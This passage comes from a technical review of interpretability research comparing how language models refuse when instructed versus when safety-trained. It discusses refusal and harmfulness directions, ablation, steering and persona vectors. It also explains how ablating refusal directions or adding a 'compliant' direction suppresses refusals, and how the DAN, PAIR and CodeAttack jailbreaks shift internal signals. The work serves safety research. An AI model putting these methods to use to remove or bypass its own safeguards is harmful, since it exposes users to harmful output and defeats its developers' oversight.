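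The depth at which refusal was strongest also depended on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the average length of the activations there. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, it peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after training on plain examples or with ORPO, then declined. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. A prompted vector from layer 25 would therefore be compared with the refusal direction near its peak for the first two methods, but there would be no such peak for training with reasoning.

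One reason may be that a model trained to reason before answering does not have to settle on refusal by the end of the prompt. It can first work out in its written reasoning whether the request is harmful. Activations are usually recorded before this reasoning starts, so they would capture the request's initial effect on the model but perhaps not the decision to refuse. If this explanation is right, a fair comparison would also need activations from the end of the reasoning.

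The components with the largest effect on refusal also changed with the training method. Nguyen and colleagues measured each component's contribution by replacing its activations with those from a contrasting prompt. In the Llama model trained on plain examples, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, with a score of −0.33, meaning it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, with a score of +0.90 in favour of refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. These rankings vary in reliability, but in Llama they were fairly stable for the first two methods.

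The cleanest comparison is between plain examples and written reasoning, because both used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so Nguyen and colleagues assembled a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it, and some of its differences may come from the data. Still, training the same base model on the same requests produced two kinds of refusal, so a prompted vector that matches one may not match the other.

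### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to reply without an instruction the way it replied with one. To train refusal this way, a developer might tell a compliant model to decline harmful requests, save its answers to several thousand harmful and harmless requests, and fine-tune a copy on the requests and answers alone. The copy then refuses harmful requests with no instruction in the prompt, so its refusals count as trained, although every refusal in its training data was prompted.

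Let $c$ be the instruction, $x$ a request and $y$ a reply. The original model has weights $\theta_0$ and the copy has weights $\theta$. In its exact form, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c, x)\ \big\Vert\ p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\,\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Fine-tuning on sampled replies approximates this. If the loss reaches zero, the copy without the instruction behaves exactly like the original with it, on the requests used for training.

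The loss compares only outputs. It still constrains the last activation, because the model computes its token probabilities from that vector. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, two different vectors will rarely give identical probabilities. The loss constrains earlier activations much less, since different activations in earlier layers can lead to the same final one.

The three invented axes from before, for harm recognition, declining and instruction-following, show how this could happen. Suppose that, halfway through the network, the instructed model has registered both the harmful request and the instruction but has not yet combined them, so its activation has shifted by $(3, 0, 3)$. The distilled copy has learned to go straight from harm to declining and has shifted by $(3, 4, 0)$. Later layers turn both into $(0, 4, 0)$, and both models write the same apology. At the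 halfway point, the cosine between the two shifts is

$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 0}{\sqrt{18}\cdot 5} \approx 0.42$$

The copy's early layers might instead have learned to produce the same shift that reading the instruction used to cause, with the rest of the network working as before. The activations would then match at most layers. Both solutions have zero loss, so which one the copy learns depends on the starting weights, the data and the details of training. Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such details matter, since changing the form of the training replies was enough to change the direction.

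The instruction used to collect the replies affects what the copy can learn. If the developer tells the original to refuse everything and trains the copy only on harmful requests, the training data contains no examples of harmless requests being answered, and the copy may refuse those as well. If she uses a conditional instruction and both kinds of request, the original's judgements of harm determine the labels, and the copy will tend to inherit its mistakes. Even if the copy matches the original on every training request, it may have learned to refuse in response to incidental wording, as in the experiment on refusal triggers described earlier, and may then behave differently from the original on new requests.

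Context distillation would cleanly test whether prompted and trained activations match. After most kinds of safety training, a model refuses different requests than the prompted model and words its refusals differently, and either could explain a difference in activations. A distilled copy gives nearly the same replies as the instructed original, so differences in its activations would have to come from how it produces those replies. A researcher would record activations from the original with the instruction and from the copy without it, on the same requests and at the same tokens, and compare them layer by layer.

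A developer who wants the activations to match can add a term to the loss that penalises differences between them:

$$\mathcal{L}'(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{l}\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert x^{(l)}_{\theta}(x) - x^{(l)}_{\theta_0}(c, x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. The copy would then also learn to reproduce the effects of the instruction's length, tone and wording, which ordinary safety training has no reason to produce.

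## What an instruction to refuse changes inside a model

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, select refusal as the response and generate the wording. An instruction to refuse could act at any of these stages, and the stage determines what the prompted activations contain. If the instruction strengthens the model's detection of harm, it changes $h$, the shift for harmful content. If it only makes refusal more likely, it leaves $h$ unchanged and adds $f'$, the shift for refusing on instruction.

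### Why safety prompts work

Developers often begin a conversation with a safety prompt, which asks the model to be helpful while avoiding harmful content. In an early study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested two explanations of why this reduces harmful replies. One is that models are poor at telling harmful queries from harmless ones, and the prompt helps them do so. The other is that models already recognise harmful queries but fail to refuse them, and the prompt makes refusal more likely.

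To separate these, they needed queries that differed in little besides harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as constructing a false narrative to deceive others and constructing a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 questions of each kind, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. They then sampled 20 replies to every question from eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with no safety prompt and with each of three.

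The table shows results for six of the models with the official Llama 2 safety prompt. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the 20 replies went wrong.

| Model | Harmful, complied: no prompt | Harmful, complied: safety prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
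| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Adding a safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful questions but also increased refusals of harmless ones, which favours the explanation that it makes refusal more likely overall. Zheng and colleagues then took the final-layer activation at the last input token and used PCA to reduce it to two dimensions. A straight line largely separated harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. All three safety prompts instead moved the activations in similar directions, usually with a component along the direction in which refusal became more likely. This was clearest for harmful questions. They concluded that safety prompts make refusal more likely overall rather than helping the model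 distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

A training experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues trained the safety prompt's token vectors with two objectives. One moved harmful questions towards refusal and harmless questions away from it, and the other pushed the two kinds of question further apart in harmfulness. On a separate set of 100 harmful questions, the eight models complied with an average of 9.8% under the original prompt and 1.6% under the trained one. Without the harmfulness objective, the figure was 1.8%. Without the refusal objective, it was 7.8%, so improving harm recognition alone did little to reduce compliance in models that could already recognise harmful questions.

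The conclusion is limited as evidence about instructions to refuse, because none of the three prompts tells the model to refuse. The Llama 2 prompt, for example, says that answers should not include harmful, unethical or illegal content. The measurement is also somewhat biased towards the second explanation, because the activation after the final layer mostly reflects what the model is about to write. The two plotted dimensions held 55% of the variance in Llama 2 Chat but only 26% in Mistral Instruct v0.1. The questions were unambiguous, which left little room for a prompt to improve recognition, though it might still help with borderline requests.

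### Bias and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to express the two explanations as numbers. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. With $z$ for the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

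Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Response bias, $c$, measures the model's general reluctance to refuse, and is negative if the model leans towards refusing. A prompt that helps the model recognize harm should raise $d'$, while one that only encourages refusal should lower $c$.

Zheng and colleagues report the reply counts needed to compute these quantities, but not the quantities themselves. The calculation fails when a count is zero, so it works for only two models with the Llama 2 prompt.

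| Model | Safety prompt | Harmful replies that refused | Harmless replies that refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | None | 97.05% | 0.25% | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Llama 2 | 99.70% | 2.40% | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | None | 99.65% | 1.15% | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | Llama 2 | 99.95% | 5.25% | 4.9 | −0.8 |

In both models the prompt changed the bias but barely changed discriminability. Discrimination may have improved slightly, because the estimates are rough, with some based on fewer than ten replies out of 2,000, and the other two prompts raised Vicuna's $d'$ to 5.1 and 5.2. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states the same pattern in its title. Its prompts include explicit orders to refuse, and some also tell the model to go ahead with safe tasks such as translating or summarising harmful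 text. These require finer judgement than a plain order to refuse, so they would be a harder test of whether prompts can improve discrimination.

### Where harm and refusal appear in the prompt

Zheng and colleagues took measurements at one token, where recognising harm and preparing to refuse may overlap. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with the last of the chat markers that follow it. Both positions have access to the whole request, but when they deleted the markers, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 Chat, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B. Processing at the markers therefore seems to contribute to refusal.

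To find out what each position represents, they looked at the models' mistakes. Ordinary cases can't separate harm from refusal, but mistakes can, and there are two kinds: harmful requests that the model accepts, and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money. For each mistaken case, with activation $x$, Zhao and colleagues computed

$$s = \cos(x,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

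where each $\mu$ is the average activation for one kind of ordinary case at the same position. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless ones to the harmless average. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The options question looked harmless to the model at the end of the request, yet by the last marker its activation resembled that of a refused bomb recipe.

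They then computed a difference in means at each position. The difference at the end of the request gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the last marker gave a refusal direction. In Llama 2 Chat, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could cause refusal. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer produced a refusal rate of 94%, and adding the refusal direction produced a rate of 100%. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

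The harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusal, so Zhao and colleagues used a task in which they should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If adding a direction makes the model represent a request about baking a cake as harmful, its answer should switch from "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should stay "No". Adding the harmfulness direction produced the switch, and adding the refusal direction generally did not. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

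However, Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, because adding it only to the earlier tokens had almost no effect. A vector added at the final token can push the model towards "No" directly, regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful. This fits their view that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals for declining, but the mismatch makes the contrast between the two directions harder to interpret.

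They also found that harmfulness directions depend on the type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. A general instruction to refuse is therefore more likely to reproduce the refusal part of a trained activation than the harm part, which varies more with the request.

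Ablation also gives some evidence that a model can refuse less and still keep moral information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a refusal direction from the weights of one layer in three models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Classifiers still detected moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy in all three. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a partial loss, but the models clearly kept a good deal of this information.

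### Separation depends on depth

A cosine averaged over layers can hide large differences between layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. The directions were closely aligned in the middle layers, peaking around layer 12, and nearly perpendicular in the late layers.

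This affects which vector a researcher should treat as trained refusal. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for Llama-3 8B from layer 12, and COSMIC chose layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. If harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart at that depth, a refusal direction from there will contain much of the harmfulness direction $h$. A vector from an instruction to refuse everything contains little or no $h$, so it could match the trained direction poorly at layer 12 and better at layer 27, even if the model declines in the same way whether prompted or trained to.

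Chua and colleagues used the late-layer separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions to study jailbreaks. At layer 27, they measured how far successful attacks extended along each direction at the end of the prompt. DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left harmfulness high and suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request until it works, suppressed harmfulness and left refusal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. Because the model complied with PAIR prompts even though they activated the refusal direction, a high projection onto that direction in a prompted model would not prove that the model is about to refuse.

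They also looked for the refusal and harmfulness directions during the reply, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. They computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmful replies, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction, from the average for refusals. They computed the harmfulness direction by subtracting the average for harmless replies from the average for the harmful ones. Both signals were strong again in replies to DAN and PAIR prompts, so the model seems to have detected the harm as it wrote, too late to stop.

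The remedy they propose, also called HARC, fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. With $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the cosine between each direction and the activation at its own position, one term of the loss on harmful prompts is

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which is zero once both cosines reach the margin $m$. A similar term covers the reply, and others discourage both signals on harmless prompts and preserve the model's normal behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. The cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers. Safety training can therefore determine how closely refusal is tied to harm. In a HARC-trained model, the refusal direction contains more harmfulness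 than before, so a vector from an order to refuse everything would probably match it less well.

### What the separation predicts for instructed refusal

Suppose that the model first registers harm at the end of the request, with strength $\eta$, and then forms a refusal signal $\rho$ at the marker tokens. If it refuses whenever $\rho$ exceeds 1, a minimal model is

$$\rho = \beta\,\eta + u + v\,\eta$$

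Here $\beta$ is how strongly the model's training links harm to refusal. An instruction to refuse everything adds $u$, whatever the request. An instruction to refuse harmful requests adds $v$ to $\beta$, so its effect depends on $\eta$. The table uses invented values for a non-refusing model. It sets $\beta = 0.3$, $\eta = 0$ for harmless requests and $\eta = 1$ for harmful ones, with $u = 1.2$ or $v = 1$ when the relevant instruction is present.

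| Instruction | $\rho$, harmless request | $\rho$, harmful request | $\rho$, harmful request with harmfulness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

An instruction to refuse everything should raise the refusal signal for every request without changing the harmfulness signal, so removing the harmfulness direction should not stop the refusals. If the model is instead told to refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals, and adding it to a harmless request should cause one. Jailbreaks that work by making a request seem harmless should therefore defeat the second instruction but not the first.

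On this account, an instruction to refuse only harmful requests imitates trained refusal more closely than an unconditional instruction to refuse. But the model may use different components to connect harm with the instruction than safety training uses to connect harm with refusal, so the activations could still differ between the point where the model recognizes harm and the point where it refuses.

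The position of the instruction also matters. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an instruction placed after the request cannot change the activation at the end of the request. Finding harmfulness unchanged there would therefore be no evidence for the prediction. A system prompt comes before the request and can influence how the model processes it. For instance, an instruction that lists forbidden topics might well strengthen $\eta$ for requests about them.

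The evidence for this account is partial. Zheng and colleagues support the claim that prompts mainly raise refusal, but they used general safety prompts and took no measurements at the end of the request. Zhao and colleagues' models refused some harmless requests, which shows that a refusal signal can arise without harm, but alarming words caused those refusals, not an instruction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that context can alter the link between the harmfulness and refusal signals. Models with access to tools still held substantial information about harmfulness but turned it into refusal differently, and much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it. Chua and colleagues studied jailbreaks rather than orders to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction, but they ablated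 refusal directions, so their results, covered in the next section, bear on the refusal signal more than on harmfulness.

A direct test would need only a system prompt of each kind, the two token positions, and a harmfulness direction computed without any instruction. The researcher would check whether the projection onto that direction at the end of the request stays the same, then subtract the direction and count the remaining refusals.

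### Persona

An instruction to refuse often describes who the model is supposed to be, as Wang and colleagues' prompt does. It may therefore change the model's persona, a general disposition such as being compliant or hostile. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* presents evidence that persona affects whether a refusal signal leads to a refusal.

The study extracts a "compliant" direction by comparing system prompts that ask for compliance and system prompts that ask for the opposite. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct lowered refusal on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, refusal fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The compliant direction was only partly opposite to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen). However, 56% of Llama's steered replies were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text, so the intervention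 often damaged the model instead of making it compliant.

To locate the effect, the study adds the refusal direction back at different depths. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 restored almost no refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 together brought the rate to 65.5%. This suggests that the persona acts late, after the model has computed the refusal signal but before it has expressed it. The failure at layer 14 is only weak support for this. With the direction added there, 95.8% of replies were classified as bypassing refusal, but a judge of harmful content scored those replies at only 0.8%, so they were not ordinary compliance either.

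The result that the study emphasises is that removing the compliant direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%. But layer 20 is also where the direction went in. If $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ the amount added, removing it immediately afterwards gives

$$(x + \alpha\hat{v}) - \hat{v}\,\hat{v}^{\top}(x + \alpha\hat{v}) = x - \hat{v}\,\hat{v}^{\top}x$$

The added amount cancels completely, whatever its size, so the recovery mostly confirms that the steering was undone. Removing the direction at layer 22 is a better test because two further layers have already processed it. This restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. Removing the direction at layer 24 restored it to only 49.8%. Much of the persona's effect on refusal therefore seems to pass through the layers just after 22, which supports a late effect in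 this model.

This suggests another way an instruction to refuse could work in a non-refusing model. An uncensored model may already form a refusal signal that its compliant persona suppresses. The instruction might then succeed by making the persona less compliant, with little change in the signal itself. The prompted vector would contain a persona shift nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a researcher who looked only at its cosine with trained refusal would underestimate how much of the trained mechanism was already there. The study shows only that a compliant persona can suppress refusal, not that a less compliant one can bring it out. A useful control would be a system prompt that describes a stern, uncooperative assistant without mentioning refusal. Subtracting its effect would show how much of the prompted vector comes from the persona shift.

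### Wording

An instruction to refuse may also change how the model phrases its refusal. A model told to refuse a harmless question has no harm to cite, whereas trained refusals often mention danger or the law. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) call this kind of vocabulary register. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, they tested whether the vectors researchers use for refusal also carry it.

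In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. The model already deflected or refused these, usually with remarks about being a language model. The researchers then added the standard refusal direction, which is the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary prompts, to the last token's activation at layer 20. When they added it at twice its natural strength, words about harm, danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A random vector of the same length gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it explained that it could not provide information that might hurt people.

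The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Each figure comes from only ten prompts. For the larger effect, however, all ten moved the same way, and a smaller Gemma model gave a similar result.

Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction carries both recognition of harmful content and the vocabulary for refusing it. These are hard to separate, because a model that represents a question as harmful would naturally give harm as its reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues saw this when their direction made Gemma 7B call yoga dangerous. Joad and colleagues found similar differences among their 11 directions. Those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from the harmful-request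 collections produced moral judgements or warnings about safety and the law.

The wording of a model's refusals can help show what a prompted vector contains. A researcher can add the vector to harmless requests, without an instruction to refuse in the prompt, and read the reasons the model gives. If the model says that baking a cake could endanger others, the vector probably contains harmfulness, perhaps because the researcher extracted it with a conditional instruction. If the model declines without a reason, the vector may contain only the part of refusal that an unconditional instruction produces. But a vector extracted with an instruction to refuse briefly could also produce refusals without reasons.

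## Experiments that compare instructed refusal with trained refusal

A model's refusals should depend on whether a request is harmful if it has been instructed to refuse only harmful requests, but not if it has been instructed to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave models each kind of instruction and ablated directions taken from harmful requests, then repeated this with directions taken from instructed refusals. Both models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already had safety training.

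### How many directions control a refusal

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. For refusal, let $S_{\text{add}}(k)$ be the share of replies to harmless questions that are coherent refusals after researchers add $k$ directions. Let $S_{\text{abl}}(k)$ be the share of replies that are coherent answers after researchers ablate $k$ directions from a model that would otherwise refuse. Refusal has steering dimensionality $t$ if both scores satisfy

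$$S(k+1) \ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

The scores must also level off at a high value. Otherwise a set of useless directions would count as one-dimensional control, because its score would be flat from the start.

They built 200 contrast pairs for each kind of refusal. One set used harmful and harmless requests, and the other used the written refusals and answers described earlier. They extracted 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions from the 200 activation differences in each set, using k-means, PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD). K-means sorts the differences into $k$ clusters and averages each one, so with one cluster it gives the ordinary difference in means. SVD resembles PCA but does not subtract the average first.

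The ablation tests used the four combinations of request and instruction described earlier, with 50 prompts per combination and three sampled replies per prompt. With only 50 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the tests can detect only large differences.

One direction derived from harmful requests was enough to control ordinary refusals. Adding it to the model's activations on harmless questions made the model refuse almost as reliably as adding several directions did. Ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the system prompt told the model to decline them, but had little effect when the system prompt told the model to refuse every request.

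Directions from written refusals gave much poorer control. In Llama, K-means scores mostly stopped improving after three directions, and ablating as many as five was ineffective in all four conditions. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but badly damaged the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of refusal "occupy distinct structures in activation space", and that instructed refusal has the more complex structure.

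They also conclude that several distinct directions can control refusal of harmful requests. The evidence for this is better in Qwen than in Llama. Write each activation difference as $\delta_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is the average and the $e_i$ sum to zero. The first SVD direction is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i \cdot v)^2 = n(\mu\cdot v)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i\cdot v)^2$$

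while PCA maximises only the last term. If $\mu$ is large, SVD will nearly reproduce the difference in means. K-means and SVD were the two methods that worked in Llama, so they may have found much the same direction twice. In Qwen all three worked, and PCA has no built-in tendency to return the average.

### What the ablation results establish

The minimal model in the previous section predicts the result for the conditional instruction, because a direction computed from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests includes $h$, the shift for harmful content. With that direction removed, the language model may still represent the instruction but no longer represent requests as harmful, so the instruction isn't triggered.

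The result for the unconditional instruction looks like evidence that trained and instructed refusal use separate mechanisms, but the same result could occur if they shared one. In the invented example used earlier, with axes for harm recognition, declining and instruction-following, the trained contrast was $(3, 4, 0)$ and the contrast for an instruction to refuse everything was $(0, 4, 3)$. Both contain the same 4 units of declining. Ablating the trained direction, which is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ at length one, removes the whole trained contrast. The instructed contrast becomes

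$$(0, 4, 3) - 3.2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (-1.92,\ 1.44,\ 3)$$

and so keeps more than a third of its declining. If one unit is enough to make the model refuse, ablation will stop the trained refusals and leave the instructed ones, though both use the same declining axis. A fairer test would ablate a direction with as little harm recognition in it as possible, such as the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues computed at the last marker token.

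The depth of the ablation may also matter. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer, but Wang and colleagues ablated only between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network, or roughly layers 11 to 21 in Llama. Because the instruction stays in the prompt, later layers could attend to it again and restore the refusal signal. They could do the same with a harmful request, yet ablation worked on those requests. This explanation therefore holds only if later layers respond more strongly to an instruction to refuse than to a harmful request.

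The failure of the directions from written refusals at five dimensions is weak evidence that instructed refusal needs more than five. These directions come from the end of finished replies, long after the point that determines whether a model refuses. In Llama, they also failed to suppress ordinary refusals of harmful requests, which a single direction from the other contrast could control. They seem to have captured little of what leads to either kind of refusal.

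Wang and colleagues did not extract a direction by comparing activations at the end of the prompt with and without the instruction to refuse everything. Such a direction would come from just before the reply, as the harmful-request direction does, and it might control instructed refusal well on its own. If it did, its cosine similarity with the harmful-request direction would also be more informative, because both would come from the same point.

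Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the directions damaged Qwen's text because the directions are entangled with general abilities. Writing a refusal on command may be ordinary instruction-following, and removing what it depends on would then harm other instructed writing too. But removing any three or five directions might have damaged a model this small, and Wang and colleagues report no test with random directions.

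Even a clear separation would apply only to models that already have safety training. A non-refusing model told to refuse might use a mechanism for declining that it learned in pre-training. Safety training might then connect harm to that mechanism, or it might build a second one and leave the first to handle instructions to refuse. Only building a second mechanism would produce the separation that Wang and colleagues describe. Testing which happens requires the comparison set out earlier, between one checkpoint under instruction and a safety-trained copy of it. A researcher could extract the copy's refusal direction, ablate it from the original checkpoint while instructing that checkpoint to refuse everything, and count the remaining refusals.

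### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm or an instruction to refuse, and studies of these refusals show how similar refusals with different causes can be. Joad and colleagues compared the refusal directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. In Gemma, directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Noisy estimates don't explain these values, because directions computed from fresh sets of prompts within a single category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. The categories also fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

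Some of the similarity may still come from the experimental design. For ten of the 11 categories, the harmless prompts used in the contrast came from the same pool. Any peculiarity of that pool, such as its topics or phrasing, would appear in all ten directions and make them more alike. This effect is systematic, so larger samples would not remove it.

The finding that all the directions have nearly the same effect when added also needs qualification. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts chosen so that each model refused exactly half before steering. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Directions can easily look interchangeable when each is strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests kept refusal rates near half, at 50% of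 harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones. But in another test, which used 25 harmful prompts that Qwen had refused before steering, adding this direction stopped the model from refusing 60% of them. The direction seems to have changed which prompts Qwen refused more than how many it refused.

Ablation gave more varied results. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model stopped refusing after ablation, out of a common pool that each model had refused. The last row uses a direction computed from prompts drawn in turn from all 11 categories.

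| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests worded to look harmful | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with their other finding that refusals of ordinary harmful requests collapsed when they ablated the safety direction. In Gemma, both results could be true only if such requests made up a very small part of the pool.

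The last row is more informative. A single direction removed most refusals in all three models, provided that it came from refusals with many different causes. The invented example suggests why. Suppose that each category's direction has 4 units of declining, which all of them share, and 3 units along an axis for its own reason, with the 11 reasons perpendicular to one another. Two categories then have a cosine similarity of $16/25 = 0.64$, a little above what Joad and colleagues found. Averaging all 11 keeps the 4 units of declining, but the reasons partly cancel and leave a length of only

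$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.90$$

Ablating one category's direction from a refusal with an unrelated cause again leaves 1.44 of the refusal's 4 units of declining, while ablating the mixed direction leaves about 0.2. The mixed direction could therefore suppress refusals that no single category's direction can.

This is an easy way to extend the work of Wang and colleagues. If instructed refusal shares a refusal component with other kinds of refusal, the mixed direction should suppress it where their safety direction did not. If the model keeps refusing, the case for a separate mechanism becomes much stronger. Joad and colleagues did not instruct their models to refuse, so their results do not show which would happen.

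They also measured how each direction changes the reason for a refusal. For each direction, they took 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused, steered the model with the direction, and had a language model classify the replies. In Gemma, the directions from requests that treat the model as human and from requests that exceed its abilities made every refusal cite the model's own limits, even though the prompts were harmful. In Llama, the direction from requests that treat the model as human did not have this effect, and safety was still the most common reason, at 48%. A researcher could run the same test on a vector from an instruction to refuse everything. If many of the refusals gave no reason, that would suggest the vector contains little besides declining.

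### Refusals for ignorance and for danger

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares models before and after refusal training, but does not instruct either version to refuse. Copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it were trained first to decline questions they could not answer and then on data for safety refusals. Training in the reverse order greatly reduced the models' general ability. The table shows the highest cosine similarity at any layer between the directions for the two kinds of refusal.

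| Model | Before extra refusal training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.699 |

Training the models explicitly for both kinds of refusal made the directions slightly less similar in every case, but most of the similarity remained. The starting models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the table cannot show how the similarity arose.

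The researchers describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing through a shared component, then represents the reason for refusing in the last layers. The directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network. To find where they diverge, the researchers split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two and a remainder. They then measured both kinds of refusal along the remainder of the final layer's knowledge direction. The measurements stayed near zero until the last few layers, where knowledge refusals moved one way and safety refusals the other.

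Part of this pattern follows from the calculation. For two directions $a$ and $b$ of length one, with $c$ for the unit vector halfway between them,

$$a - (a\cdot c)\,c = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b - (b\cdot c)\,c = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

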